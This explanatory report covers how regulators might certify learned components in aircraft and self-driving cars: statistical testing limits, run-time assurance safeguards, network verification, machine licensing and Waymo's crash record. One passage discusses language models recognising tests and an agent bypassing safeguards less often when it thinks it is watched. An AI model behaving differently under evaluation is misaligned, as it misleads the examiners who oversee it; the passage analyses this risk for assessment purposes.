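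A second approach is to simulate rare conditions more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. Suppose glare on wet tarmac occurs on one landing in 10,000. Engineers simulate 5,000 landings in glare, and the network fails on 50 of them, or 1%. Glare then contributes:

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ failures per landing

With ordinary sampling, engineers would expect one such failure in a million landings. But the estimate assumes that they know how common glare is, which varies between airlines, and that simulated glare affects the network as real glare does. It also doesn't cover conditions that engineers never thought to simulate. Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

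Stress testing relies on the assumption that a system which survives harsh conditions will survive mild ones. A mechanical engineer can load a bracket with twice its working weight and be fairly confident that it will hold the working weight. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this reasoning fails for software because software fails under particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. They regard stress testing as a way to find bugs, not to measure reliability. Learned components are a partial exception, since thick fog is usually harder for a camera system than thin fog. But a network that finds the runway in thick fog may still mistake a freshly painted taxiway for the runway on a clear day.

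Manufacturers may also ask for credit from earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method that has succeeded n times out of n:

chance that the next product succeeds = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes in a row, the chance that the eleventh product falls short is still one in twelve. The formula behind that figure also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

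### What an update does to the record

Suppose the landing aid has completed 250,000 approaches without a failure when its developers retrain it to cope better with snow. Strictly, the count goes back to zero, because the retrained network has different weights and has not yet made any approaches.

This applies even when the change was meant as an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase a program's failure rate without limit, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a change meant for landings in snow may also affect landings in summer.

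Frequent updates therefore prevent a fleet from building up enough evidence. A hundred airliners landing four times a day make about 36,500 approaches in three months. If the developers release a new network every three months, even a period without failures can only show that the failure rate is below about 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is eight times the limit.

Engineers can recover some of the evidence by storing the camera images and running the new network on all of them. This works fairly well for a display that has no effect on the flight. If the network steers the aircraft, different outputs lead to different positions, so the old recordings no longer show what the camera would have seen. Either way, the developers must not have trained the new network on the recordings.

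*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian inference to apply evidence from an old version of a system to a new one. The assessor has to assume that the new version is better, or probably better, which a sceptical authority would question. The paper also describes staged deployment, in which a company starts with limited use and each safe period supports a claim about a limited period ahead. This limits the risk while there is little evidence, but it makes the public part of the test.

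### Why nobody tests a pilot this way

As with the five simulator crews described earlier, five good landings in front of an examiner show only that a candidate's chance of a bad one is below 45%. A captain who retires after 20,000 hours without an accident has shown an accident rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and no authority could require a person to fly three billion hours.

Examiners can rely on a short test because they start with the strong prior belief that Littlewood and Strigini say such a test requires. The record of all the pilots who passed similar tests before justifies this belief. Earlier cases count as evidence for a new one only when the sample is large and there is good reason to think the new case belongs with the old ones, and both conditions hold for a new pilot.

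Authorities also know that pilots get worse when they are tired, ill or out of practice, so they set duty limits and require medical examinations and repeat checks. A pilot's ability usually changes smoothly with conditions, so the examiner doesn't have to test every wind speed.

None of this shows that a pilot fails less than once in a billion hours, and pilots surely fail much more often than that. The examiner's test only checks that the candidate is a normal member of a group whose errors people already know to expect. A newly trained network doesn't belong to such a group. Years of service with many learned landing aids might eventually create one, but authorities would still have to decide whether each retrained network belonged to it.

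## Limiting a learned component with a simpler safeguard

If nobody can show that a network is reliable enough, engineers can design the aircraft so that safety depends less on the network. In run-time assurance, a simple program checks the learned component's behaviour during flight and switches control to a verified fallback before a mistake becomes dangerous. The authority then mostly needs evidence about the checking program and the fallback, both of which engineers can develop by conventional methods.

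The idea is older than the current interest in AI. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to the simplex architecture, proposed for control systems in 1998. Lui Sha, one of its inventors, later described the approach as "using simplicity to control complexity".

### When to take over

Imagine a small unmanned cargo aircraft with a learned autopilot, which must stay at least 50 metres above the ground. Many times a second, the aircraft's computer goes through three steps:

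1. The learned autopilot proposes a movement of the controls.
2. A monitor calculates how low the aircraft would sink if the fallback took over now.
3. If the answer is 50 metres or less, a switch disconnects the autopilot and connects the fallback, which levels the wings and climbs.

The monitor has to act well above 50 metres because the aircraft keeps sinking while the equipment responds, and then for a little longer while the fallback stops the descent:

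height lost = sink rate × delay + sink rate² ÷ (2 × upward acceleration)

Let the aircraft sink at 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.8 seconds and a fallback that accelerates it upward at 5 metres per second squared:

10 × 0.8 + 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 18 metres

The fallback must therefore take over at 68 metres. If the aircraft sinks twice as fast, it loses 56 metres, and the takeover height rises to 106 metres. With a fixed threshold of 68 metres, the faster descent would continue to 12 metres above the ground, so the monitor has to recalculate the threshold as the sink rate changes.

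The formula also assumes a steady descent during the delay, but the autopilot is still in control and may be speeding up the descent. If it increases the sink rate by 5 metres per second every second, the height lost rises from 18 metres to about 29. The designer has to allow for this and for errors in the measured height.

If a remote supervisor took over instead of the automatic fallback and needed ten seconds to respond, the aircraft would lose 110 metres in that time, even if it stayed at the slower sink rate.

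### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standards organisation ASTM International first published its standard on run-time assurance, F3269, in 2017. ASTM wrote the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), for unmanned aircraft but says it may also suit parts of crewed ones.

In the standard's terms, the learned autopilot is the complex function, 50 metres is the predefined bound and 68 metres is the trigger threshold. The design allows for the aircraft crossing the threshold, but if it crosses the bound, the safeguard has failed, even if the aircraft hits nothing.

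The safeguard consists of the monitor, the switch, one or more fallbacks, and an input manager that checks data before the other parts use it. Designers must measure every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery. They must also make sure that the switch always passes on exactly one set of commands, that switching does not jolt the aircraft dangerously, and that the system detects and handles failures in the safeguard itself.

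They also have to work out where the safeguard protects the aircraft:

coverage = conditions where a monitor works ∩ conditions where a fallback works

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. For the cargo aircraft, the monitor might work wherever the terrain map is accurate, and the fallback wherever the aircraft can climb faster than the ground rises. In a steep valley, the monitor would detect the danger, but climbing would not avoid it. The designers must either add a second fallback that turns the aircraft around or forbid flights in such valleys.

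ASTM recommends, but does not require, that designers choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent control from switching back and forth between the autopilot and the fallback. Designers decide what rate is acceptable. ASTM also advises against using a safeguard to make up for a badly designed complex function.

### What the safeguard buys

Run-time assurance moves the strictest requirements from the network to the safeguard. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the parts of the safeguard need the same assurance level as the function they limit. If breaking the height limit could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch, input manager and fallback all need level A. Level A is demanding, but engineers can trace the monitor's few formulas to requirements, which they cannot do with the network's weights.

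The safeguard also makes the failure rates easier to test. If the autopilot would break the height limit once in 1,000 flight hours, and the safeguard fails to stop it once in a million attempts, the combined rate is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours without a violation would support the first figure, and three million successful takeovers, mostly simulated, would support the second. Both tests are feasible, unlike three billion hours of flying. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the safeguard does not tend to fail in the same situations as the autopilot.

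ASTM also wants developers to be able to upgrade a complex function after approval with little further certification work. This could help with neural networks, whose earlier test results no longer count once they are retrained. But the calculation above relies on the autopilot's rate of one violation in 1,000 hours, so developers would have to demonstrate that rate again after retraining it. To avoid retesting after each update, they would have to assume that the autopilot would always violate the limit without the safeguard, and show that the safeguard alone meets the 10⁻⁹ requirement.

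One of the standard's examples places a safeguard around an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a system that learns in service, because the developer would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. With run-time assurance, the developer has to show only that the safeguard can contain those changes. The example also includes a pilot, who can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls if the first fallback is not enough.

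### The same design around a human pilot

Another of the standard's examples is ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force uses on the F-16. In this example, the complex function is a licensed pilot. ASTM treats the licence as some evidence of quality, but notes that people behave and fail in ways a licence does not fully address.

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it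 is clear of the ground. The pilot can override the system.

Waiting until the last moment to pull up leaves less margin, but it keeps the system from interfering when a fighter pilot is flying low on purpose. An earlier threshold would produce more unwanted pull-ups, and pilots might start overriding them.

Air Combat Command reports that the test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent, this supports a failure rate below about one in 560. They were probably not fully independent, because each flight included an average of 16.

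The system entered service in 2014. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin in Israel said that it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). In one earlier case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre and woke as the aircraft was recovering. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into terrain. These figures come from organisations that developed or operate the system, and they do not include how often it pulled up unnecessarily. Israel will install the system on its own F-16s, NEWSru.co.il also reports, and the US Navy is starting to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reported in September 2026.

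Garmin's Emergency Autoland is a safeguard for light aircraft whose pilot cannot fly. According to The Air Current, it was inspired by a fatal Learjet flight in which the cabin lost pressure and the pilots became incapacitated. By June 2026 the system was on more than 2,000 aeroplanes, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

A pilot or passenger can start Emergency Autoland with a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* also describes two automatic triggers. If the aircraft flies erratically, the system steadies it and checks whether the pilot responds. If the cabin loses pressure, the system descends before making the same check. If the pilot doesn't respond, the system broadcasts a Mayday call, waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic, and announces where it will land.

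Garmin's Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically, chose an airport near Denver and landed there.

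Neither pilot was incapacitated. Their company said they left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why they had lost pressure, and could not use only part of the emergency system. They monitored it and were ready to take over. While it was on, the system broadcast "pilot incapacitation" on the radio, and the tower closed the airport to other aircraft.

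The fallback worked, but the radio message was wrong about the pilots. The system cannot measure consciousness, so it relies on whether anyone touches the controls. Two alert pilots who decide not to interfere therefore produce the same signal as two unconscious ones. The landing is also weak evidence of reliability, because one success cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 95% at the usual confidence level. Trust in the system has to come mainly from the testing behind its approval.

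### How safeguards fail

Some tasks have no safe fallback. The cargo aircraft can climb away from the ground, and the German Aerospace Center has designed a cargo drone that ends its flight if it strays toward a populated area, but an airliner carrying passengers can't do the same. If its learned landing system fails, ordinary software can fly a go-around, but the aircraft still has to land somewhere. Engineers often choose a learned component because no simple program can do the job, so they may not have a simple program to finish the job if that component fails.

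A monitor can also fail because it uses the same faulty data as the component it checks. If the airliner's camera has shifted on its bracket, a monitor that relies on that camera will be wrong in the same way as the network. ASTM requires two kinds of check on incoming data: one rejects values outside a plausible range, and the other checks measurements against each other using known relationships. On the first Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor read about 20 degrees too high. That reading might have passed a range check, but comparing it with the reading from the sensor on the other side would have shown that one of them was wrong. With only two sensors, the comparison does not show which one is faulty.

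A further difficulty with the landing system is that its monitor has no clear limit to check. A height of 40 metres breaks the cargo aircraft's limit, whatever caused the autopilot's error. But if the landing system's network mistakes a taxiway for a runway, the position it outputs is still plausible. If GPS is not accurate enough to tell the two apart, the monitor has to assess whether the image is unlike those in the training data.

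In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Liang, Li and Srikant tested such detectors on standard photographs, setting them to accept 95% of familiar images. In one comparison, a simple detector based on the network's own confidence accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, while an improved detector accepted 4.3%. The improved detector still rejected 5% of the familiar images, which would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average with a camera taking ten images a second. Engineers could require several rejections in a row, but this helps less than it seems to because consecutive images are so alike. The rates also depend on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose, and an aircraft may encounter different ones.

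False alarms can outweigh the benefits of a monitor even when its accuracy looks high. Let the network choose the wrong runway on one approach in 10,000, and let the monitor catch 99% of these errors while rejecting 1% of good approaches. Over a million approaches:

- wrong approaches caught: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- good approaches broken off: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The aircraft would make about 100 needless go-arounds for every useful one. A go-around is much safer than landing on a taxiway, but it adds work for the crew and brings the aircraft back into busy airspace. If each needless go-around carried more than about a hundredth of the risk of a wrong landing, the monitor would do more harm than good. Even if the risk were much lower than that, the airline would probably ask for a less sensitive monitor, which would miss more wrong approaches.

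### Proving properties of the network

Another approach is to prove mathematically that the network itself cannot do certain things. Much of this work began with the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the planned successor to TCAS II, which tells airline crews to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Christensen and colleagues note that TCAS II often gives false alerts.

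The designers of ACAS X calculated in advance how good each possible instruction would be in each situation. The resulting table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it was larger than 2 gigabytes. A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space.

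Reluplex, described earlier, can prove properties of small networks of this kind, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Other methods calculate the range of outputs that a range of inputs could produce. They can handle larger networks but sometimes can't determine whether a property holds. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for collision avoidance in which no tool both gave a definite answer in every case and scaled to large problems.

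Verification tools have since handled much larger networks, but on narrower questions. The 2022 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included an image classifier with 138 million weights. The tools had to determine whether limited changes to a particular picture, in some cases to a single pixel, could change the network's answer. Such a proof for one runway photograph would not cover the next photograph or show that the original answer was right.

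### Storing the network's mistakes

The collision-avoidance design described earlier is called a safety net. It keeps corrections for a network's known errors in a small table. When the system needs an instruction, it checks the table first and runs the network only if the situation is not there. Engineers have already found these errors on the ground, so the system does not have to recognise them in flight, as a run-time monitor must.

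An earlier version divided part of the problem into 304,000 boxes, each covering a continuous range of situations. Verification tools checked whether the network agreed with the original table throughout each box, and the system stored the table's answers for any box that did not pass. The network agreed with the table about 95% of the time.

In their August 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues instead ran their networks at every point on a finer grid. They used simplified versions of ACAS X, with 40 small networks for turns and nine for climbs and descents. Each turning network covers 53,792 situations, and each climbing and descending network covers about four million. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes and were right on at least 97% of the data. For a single turning network, that would leave at most about 1,600 corrections to store. The safety nets made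 the turning system almost 1,000 times smaller than its original table, and the climbing and descending system more than ten times smaller.

The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, but it is reasonable here because the networks only have to memorise a finite table, and testing covers every entry.

The finer grid gives a guarantee only at its points, whereas the earlier boxes covered every situation inside them. The simplified turning system also keeps both aircraft at the same fixed speed, and the full versions of ACAS X have up to 10,000 times as many situations.

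### Proving the monitor's code

Run-time assurance relies on ordinary code that has to be extremely reliable. Engineers can prove mathematically that such code meets its specification, but this can take a lot of work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

A height monitor is a far smaller program with a precise specification, so proving it correct should take much less work.

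Engineers would still have to check the specification against the real aircraft. The cargo aircraft's takeover height of 68 metres depends on the fallback being able to accelerate the aircraft upward at 5 metres per second squared. If ice on the wings reduces this to 3, the aircraft loses about 25 metres instead of 18 and sinks to 43 metres, even though the monitor's code meets its specification.

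## Examining the machine as if it were a pilot or driver

Proofs and safeguards are ways to approve equipment, whereas pilots earn approval by flying for an examiner. Some engineers and lawyers think autonomous systems should be tested in a similar way. Regulators already compare automated vehicles with human drivers, so there is some experience of how well the comparison works.

### Licences for machines

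Human licences come in grades. A student pilot may fly alone only with an instructor's permission, and a private pilot needs a further rating to fly in cloud. In the United States, an airline captain with fewer than 100 hours in command of an aircraft type must add 100 feet and half a mile to the normal weather minimums for landing. Authorities recheck pilots regularly and can withdraw their privileges.

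A machine's licence could work the same way. An authority might first allow the hypothetical landing aid at ten airports in daylight, add dusk and rain after further tests, and withdraw the permission for rain if the aid performed badly in it. California does something similar for self-driving cars, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public.

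Missy Cummings, who proposed the taxonomy of AI hazards mentioned earlier, has argued for adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. The case for an examination is that authorities already approve pilots without a specification of their judgement, so they could also assess a learned system by what it does. Cummings and David Britton have also compared how American regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices deal with automation. Simon Smith, in *Inside the Pyramid* (2022), puts the transfer of decisions from people to systems first among three features that strain existing regulation. Much of the regulation of those decisions consists of licensing the people who make them.

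The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *Developing Danger*, proposes a different kind of licence, with no standard examination. The manufacturer publishes a safety case, which covers how well its system should perform and how well it does. Anyone, including the regulator, can comment, and the manufacturer has to answer in public. If the regulator finds the safety case reasonable, the manufacturer certifies that its product matches the safety case and starts selling it. The safety case can also include what the manufacturer will do after the sale, as it learns how the product performs. Smith thinks licensing is most justified where a failure could do serious, irreversible harm to people who never chose to use the product, and no payment could make up for it.

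This proposal avoids a test designed for people, but the regulator must rely on the manufacturer's account. If the safety case for the landing aid leaves out worn paint, the regulator has to notice. Public comments might help, since a pilot who flies to an airport with worn markings could point out the omission. Stamp, in *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems*, warns that technology companies know much more than their regulators and can gain influence over them. Stamp still prefers approval before use to assigning blame after an accident, because approval settles everyone's duties in advance.

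### Objections to a machine's licence

The FAA's main objection is that an examination designed around human errors would check a machine for the wrong errors. Examiners could write new tests for machines, but developers could then train their systems on those tests. Practising for a driving test usually makes a person a better driver, but a network trained on 500 test approaches might improve on those approaches and very little on others. An authority would therefore have to keep its test cases secret and replace them often.

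A machine's licence would also be harder to take away than a pilot's. An airline can replace a suspended pilot, but suspending a model grounds every aircraft that relies on it, and an authority might hesitate to do that over a fault that had not yet hurt anyone.

Xu and Borson, in *The Future of Legal and Ethical Regulations for Autonomous Robotics*, doubt that autonomy needs its own kind of regulation. They note that a traffic light that responds to road sensors is also autonomous in a sense. In the United States, medical devices often need approval before sale, while carmakers certify their own cars, and Xu and Borson expect autonomous versions to follow the same rules as the rest of their sector. *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) makes the same argument. This is a good reason not to create one licence for landing aids, cars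 and insulin pumps, but a weaker objection to licensing within a sector. Aviation and road transport already license people, and an autonomous system in either one does a licensed person's job.

### How a check flight works

An American examiner works from a published list of tasks, each with its own tolerances. In a steep turn at 45 degrees of bank, the candidate has to stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude and 10 knots of the starting speed. A candidate who drifts outside these limits once and promptly corrects may still pass, but one who keeps drifting, doesn't correct, or makes the examiner take the controls will fail. The examiner also asks questions, such as why the candidate would divert to one airport and not another, to check whether a good decision was just luck.

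In an airline pilot's simulator check, the examiner can simulate an engine failure just as the aircraft reaches takeoff speed, then ask for an approach and a go-around on the remaining engine. American captains return every six months for a check or an approved training session. Once a year, an examiner also watches them on an ordinary flight.

After a few hours of this, the examiner lets the pilot carry passengers for months. That is reasonable if the pilot's skill carries over to similar situations, if the pilot flies much the same way when nobody is watching, and if skill fades slowly.

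### Whether skill carries over

An examiner can assume that a pilot's skill carries over from one crosswind landing to similar ones, but an authority would have to test whether a network's performance does. Engineers could extend the robustness tests described earlier by changing details that should not matter, such as the colour of a hangar, and checking whether the network's estimate of the runway position changes. A computer could run a thousand such variations in very little time, which would be impractical in a pilot's test.

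But the examiner's questions have no good equivalent. The landing aid can't explain its choice, and a system that produces explanations in words may give one that has little to do with how it reached its decision.

### Whether conduct under test matches conduct in service

People behave differently when someone is watching. A driver who keeps to the speed limit during a test may speed afterwards. Many airlines therefore supplement pilot checks by analysing data recorded on ordinary flights, and some also invite observers into the cockpit who report what they see without naming the crew.

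The landing aid's network gives the same output for the same image whether or not an examiner is on board.

Programmers can make ordinary software behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution only then. An examiner who tested the cars only in the laboratory would have passed them.

Some language models can recognise a test without being programmed to. The UK's AI Security Institute examines such models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

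A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would otherwise. The blogger cheema (2026) makes this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which discusses Anthropic's own audit of the model. In 43% of the transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

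The size of the effect matters a great deal to an examiner. Suppose an agent bypasses a safeguard in 1% of cases that it treats as real and in 0.1% of cases that it treats as tests. If it treats 96% of the examiner's cases as tests, the examiner will measure:

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 1% ≈ 0.14%

If the agent treats everything in service as real, the true rate there would be about seven times as high. Engineers can look for such a gap by running the same scenario with and without signs of a test. They can also review what the agent did in ordinary service.

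This concern applies to language models and agents built on them, such as one that plans routes or reads a controller's instructions, but not to a small network that locates runway corners or recommends a cruising altitude. Some carmakers now build driving systems on models trained on language as well as driving, so examiners may need to consider it for cars too.

### Whether ability changes slowly

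Checking a person every six months makes sense because skill fades with age or lack of practice. A neural network that is frozen between updates doesn't lose skill this way, but an update can change its behavior completely in every vehicle at once. An authority would therefore need to recheck the network after each significant update, and also when its surroundings change, for example when an airport builds a taxiway that looks like a runway.

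Oxa, a British developer of self-driving software, wants the UK's rules to reflect that frequent updates can improve safety. It also wants regulators to use in-service monitoring as much as possible, because approval before use will not reveal every problem. Oxa has a commercial interest in both, but its argument for updates is sound, since requiring months of approval for every correction would keep vehicles with known faults on the road.

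However, monitoring in service may detect a worse version too late. The driverless taxi company Waymo mostly combines crashes from all its software versions, because dividing the miles among them would weaken the statistics. At the company's average rate, a version that drove 50 million miles would have about 0.6 crashes involving a serious injury or death. A version five times as dangerous would average fewer than three over the same distance, with about a 6% chance of having none.

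### The careful and competent driver

Road regulators have made the most progress in using the good human driver as a standard for machines. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

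The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from criminal law. A British court convicts someone of careless driving if their driving fell below the standard it would expect of such a driver, and of dangerous driving if it fell far below. The court considers what one person did at one moment, with evidence from witnesses and perhaps a video. But an engineer who approves software before it drives anywhere needs to know what to measure and what result is good enough. Oxa has asked the government to clarify how the standard should inform acceptance criteria.

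UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, in which a car follows its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. Its guidance includes a simple model of a competent driver that engineers can use in calculations. The model covers three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which slows the car at 0.774 g.

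Let a car cut in that is travelling 10 metres per second slower than the automated one. Before the modelled driver brakes, the gap shrinks by:

10 × (0.4 + 0.75) = 11.5 metres

The gap shrinks by about another 9.5 metres before the two speeds match, so the modelled driver needs a gap of about 21 metres. With a gap of 25 metres, the driver would avoid the crash, so the system must avoid it too, but with 15 metres the crash is classed as unavoidable. A second model in the guidance, from the European Commission's research centre, assumes a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes gently before the situation becomes critical.

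These models are precise, but they cover only a few manoeuvres. They don't specify what a car should do when a police officer waves it through a red light. The British standard covers that case in principle but doesn't say how to test it. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed newer draft rules for automated driving systems in general, which again use a competent and careful driver as the benchmark. They require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, present a safety case, undergo tests and monitor its vehicles in service, so they don't rely on a few set scenarios. This approach is close to what Bryant Walker Smith proposed.

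### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest published record of driving without a human driver. It compares its crashes over the 271.3 million miles mentioned earlier with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
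| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's crash counts (about 3, 80 and 183) but not errors in the human rates, which are assumed to be exact. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis using driverless mileage from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive, which gives the study period as 2021 to 2024. The reduction is 68%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% based on the count of 64. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

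Waymo has to report almost any contact, even a scratch, while people often settle minor crashes privately. The study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, says researchers read descriptions of the driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They classed 22% as reportable or possibly reportable. This judgement affects the result, and police reporting also varies between cities. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco and 71% in Los Angeles, but Waymo's injury figures show the opposite pattern, with 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result.

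### Which humans to compare with

Waymo's benchmark includes everyone who drives an ordinary passenger vehicle on the kinds of street the company's cars use, whether they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for the time of day.

It also raises the human injury rate because, by official estimates, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%.

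Comparing Waymo with all human drivers shows how replacing them would affect safety, but a careful and competent driver is a stricter benchmark. In simulated conflicts, Waymo models such a driver as sober and looking at the hazard. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for these drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose impaired and distracted people drive a tenth of all miles but have half of the serious crashes. The rate for everyone else would be:

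0.21 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.12 per million miles

Waymo's rate would still be about a tenth of that. Its advantage in serious crashes therefore seems large enough to hold up against a much stricter benchmark, though Waymo's rate is based on only about three crashes. Newer cars don't explain the advantage either. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

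The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In many of the rear-end crashes, a human-driven car hit the Waymo car from behind.

### School buses and dark traffic lights

When an American school bus stops and extends its stop sign, drivers must wait while children cross. By early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded at least 19 cases since August of a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped bus. Five were in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Earlier, in Atlanta, a Waymo car leaving a driveway went around the front of a bus. Waymo said the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. A person in the same place would probably have guessed what was happening from the bus and the children.

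American bus drivers' counts suggest that human drivers illegally pass school buses tens of millions of times a year. Waymo's cars were unusual because they kept doing it. Austin's school police said that about 98% of drivers who receive one ticket for it never receive another. A ticketed driver can apply the lesson to every bus, but Waymo's engineers had to find the cause and correct it, and their first fix did not work in every case.

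A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused Waymo's driverless cars to fail in a way that has no real human equivalent. About 130,000 customers lost electricity, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and it said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm what it has detected, and so many requests arrived at once that replies came late. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

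If 800 driverless cars each ask for help once an hour and a reply takes one minute, about 13 workers can keep up. If dark traffic signals lead every car to ask every five minutes, the company needs 160 workers. Human drivers also get confused at dark signals, but they don't all have to wait for answers from the same office.

Neither problem shows up much in the crash statistics. Waymo's figures include crashes in which someone hits a stopped Waymo car, but not the time an ambulance loses when stuck behind one. If a car passes a bus when no child is crossing, the injury rate doesn't change, even though a car might hit a child the next time.

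### Whether a lower average is enough

Supporters of judging machines by their average harm can cite Waymo's figure that human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its cars did over the same distance. *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement by GHSA, the association of state road safety officials, criticises society for expecting driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo also cites RAND modelling which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If an authority kept Waymo's cars off the road until they made no error that a competent person would avoid, more people would probably be hurt in the meantime.

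The opposing argument is that an average can hide who bears the risk. A fleet could halve the number of injuries overall while making the walk from the school bus more dangerous. Other road users also need to predict what a car will do, and a parent who has taught a child to cross in front of a stopped bus is counting on drivers to wait. Courts don't excuse a driver for passing a stopped school bus just because the driver has gone twenty years without a crash. A good record may also be a poor guide to future risk, because an error shared by thousands of cars can cause many accidents in one day, possibly with no earlier sign of the problem.

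Before releasing new software, Waymo completes an internal safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough. It does not claim that its crash statistics show they are.

The British act has two aims: safer roads overall, and vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. Read strictly, the second aim could rule out any machine that makes a single error unfamiliar in human drivers, and no learned system could meet that standard. A more workable reading would set a maximum rate for each dangerous error that a competent driver would avoid, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance. Regulators could measure many of these rates directly, because the errors happen far more often than serious injuries.

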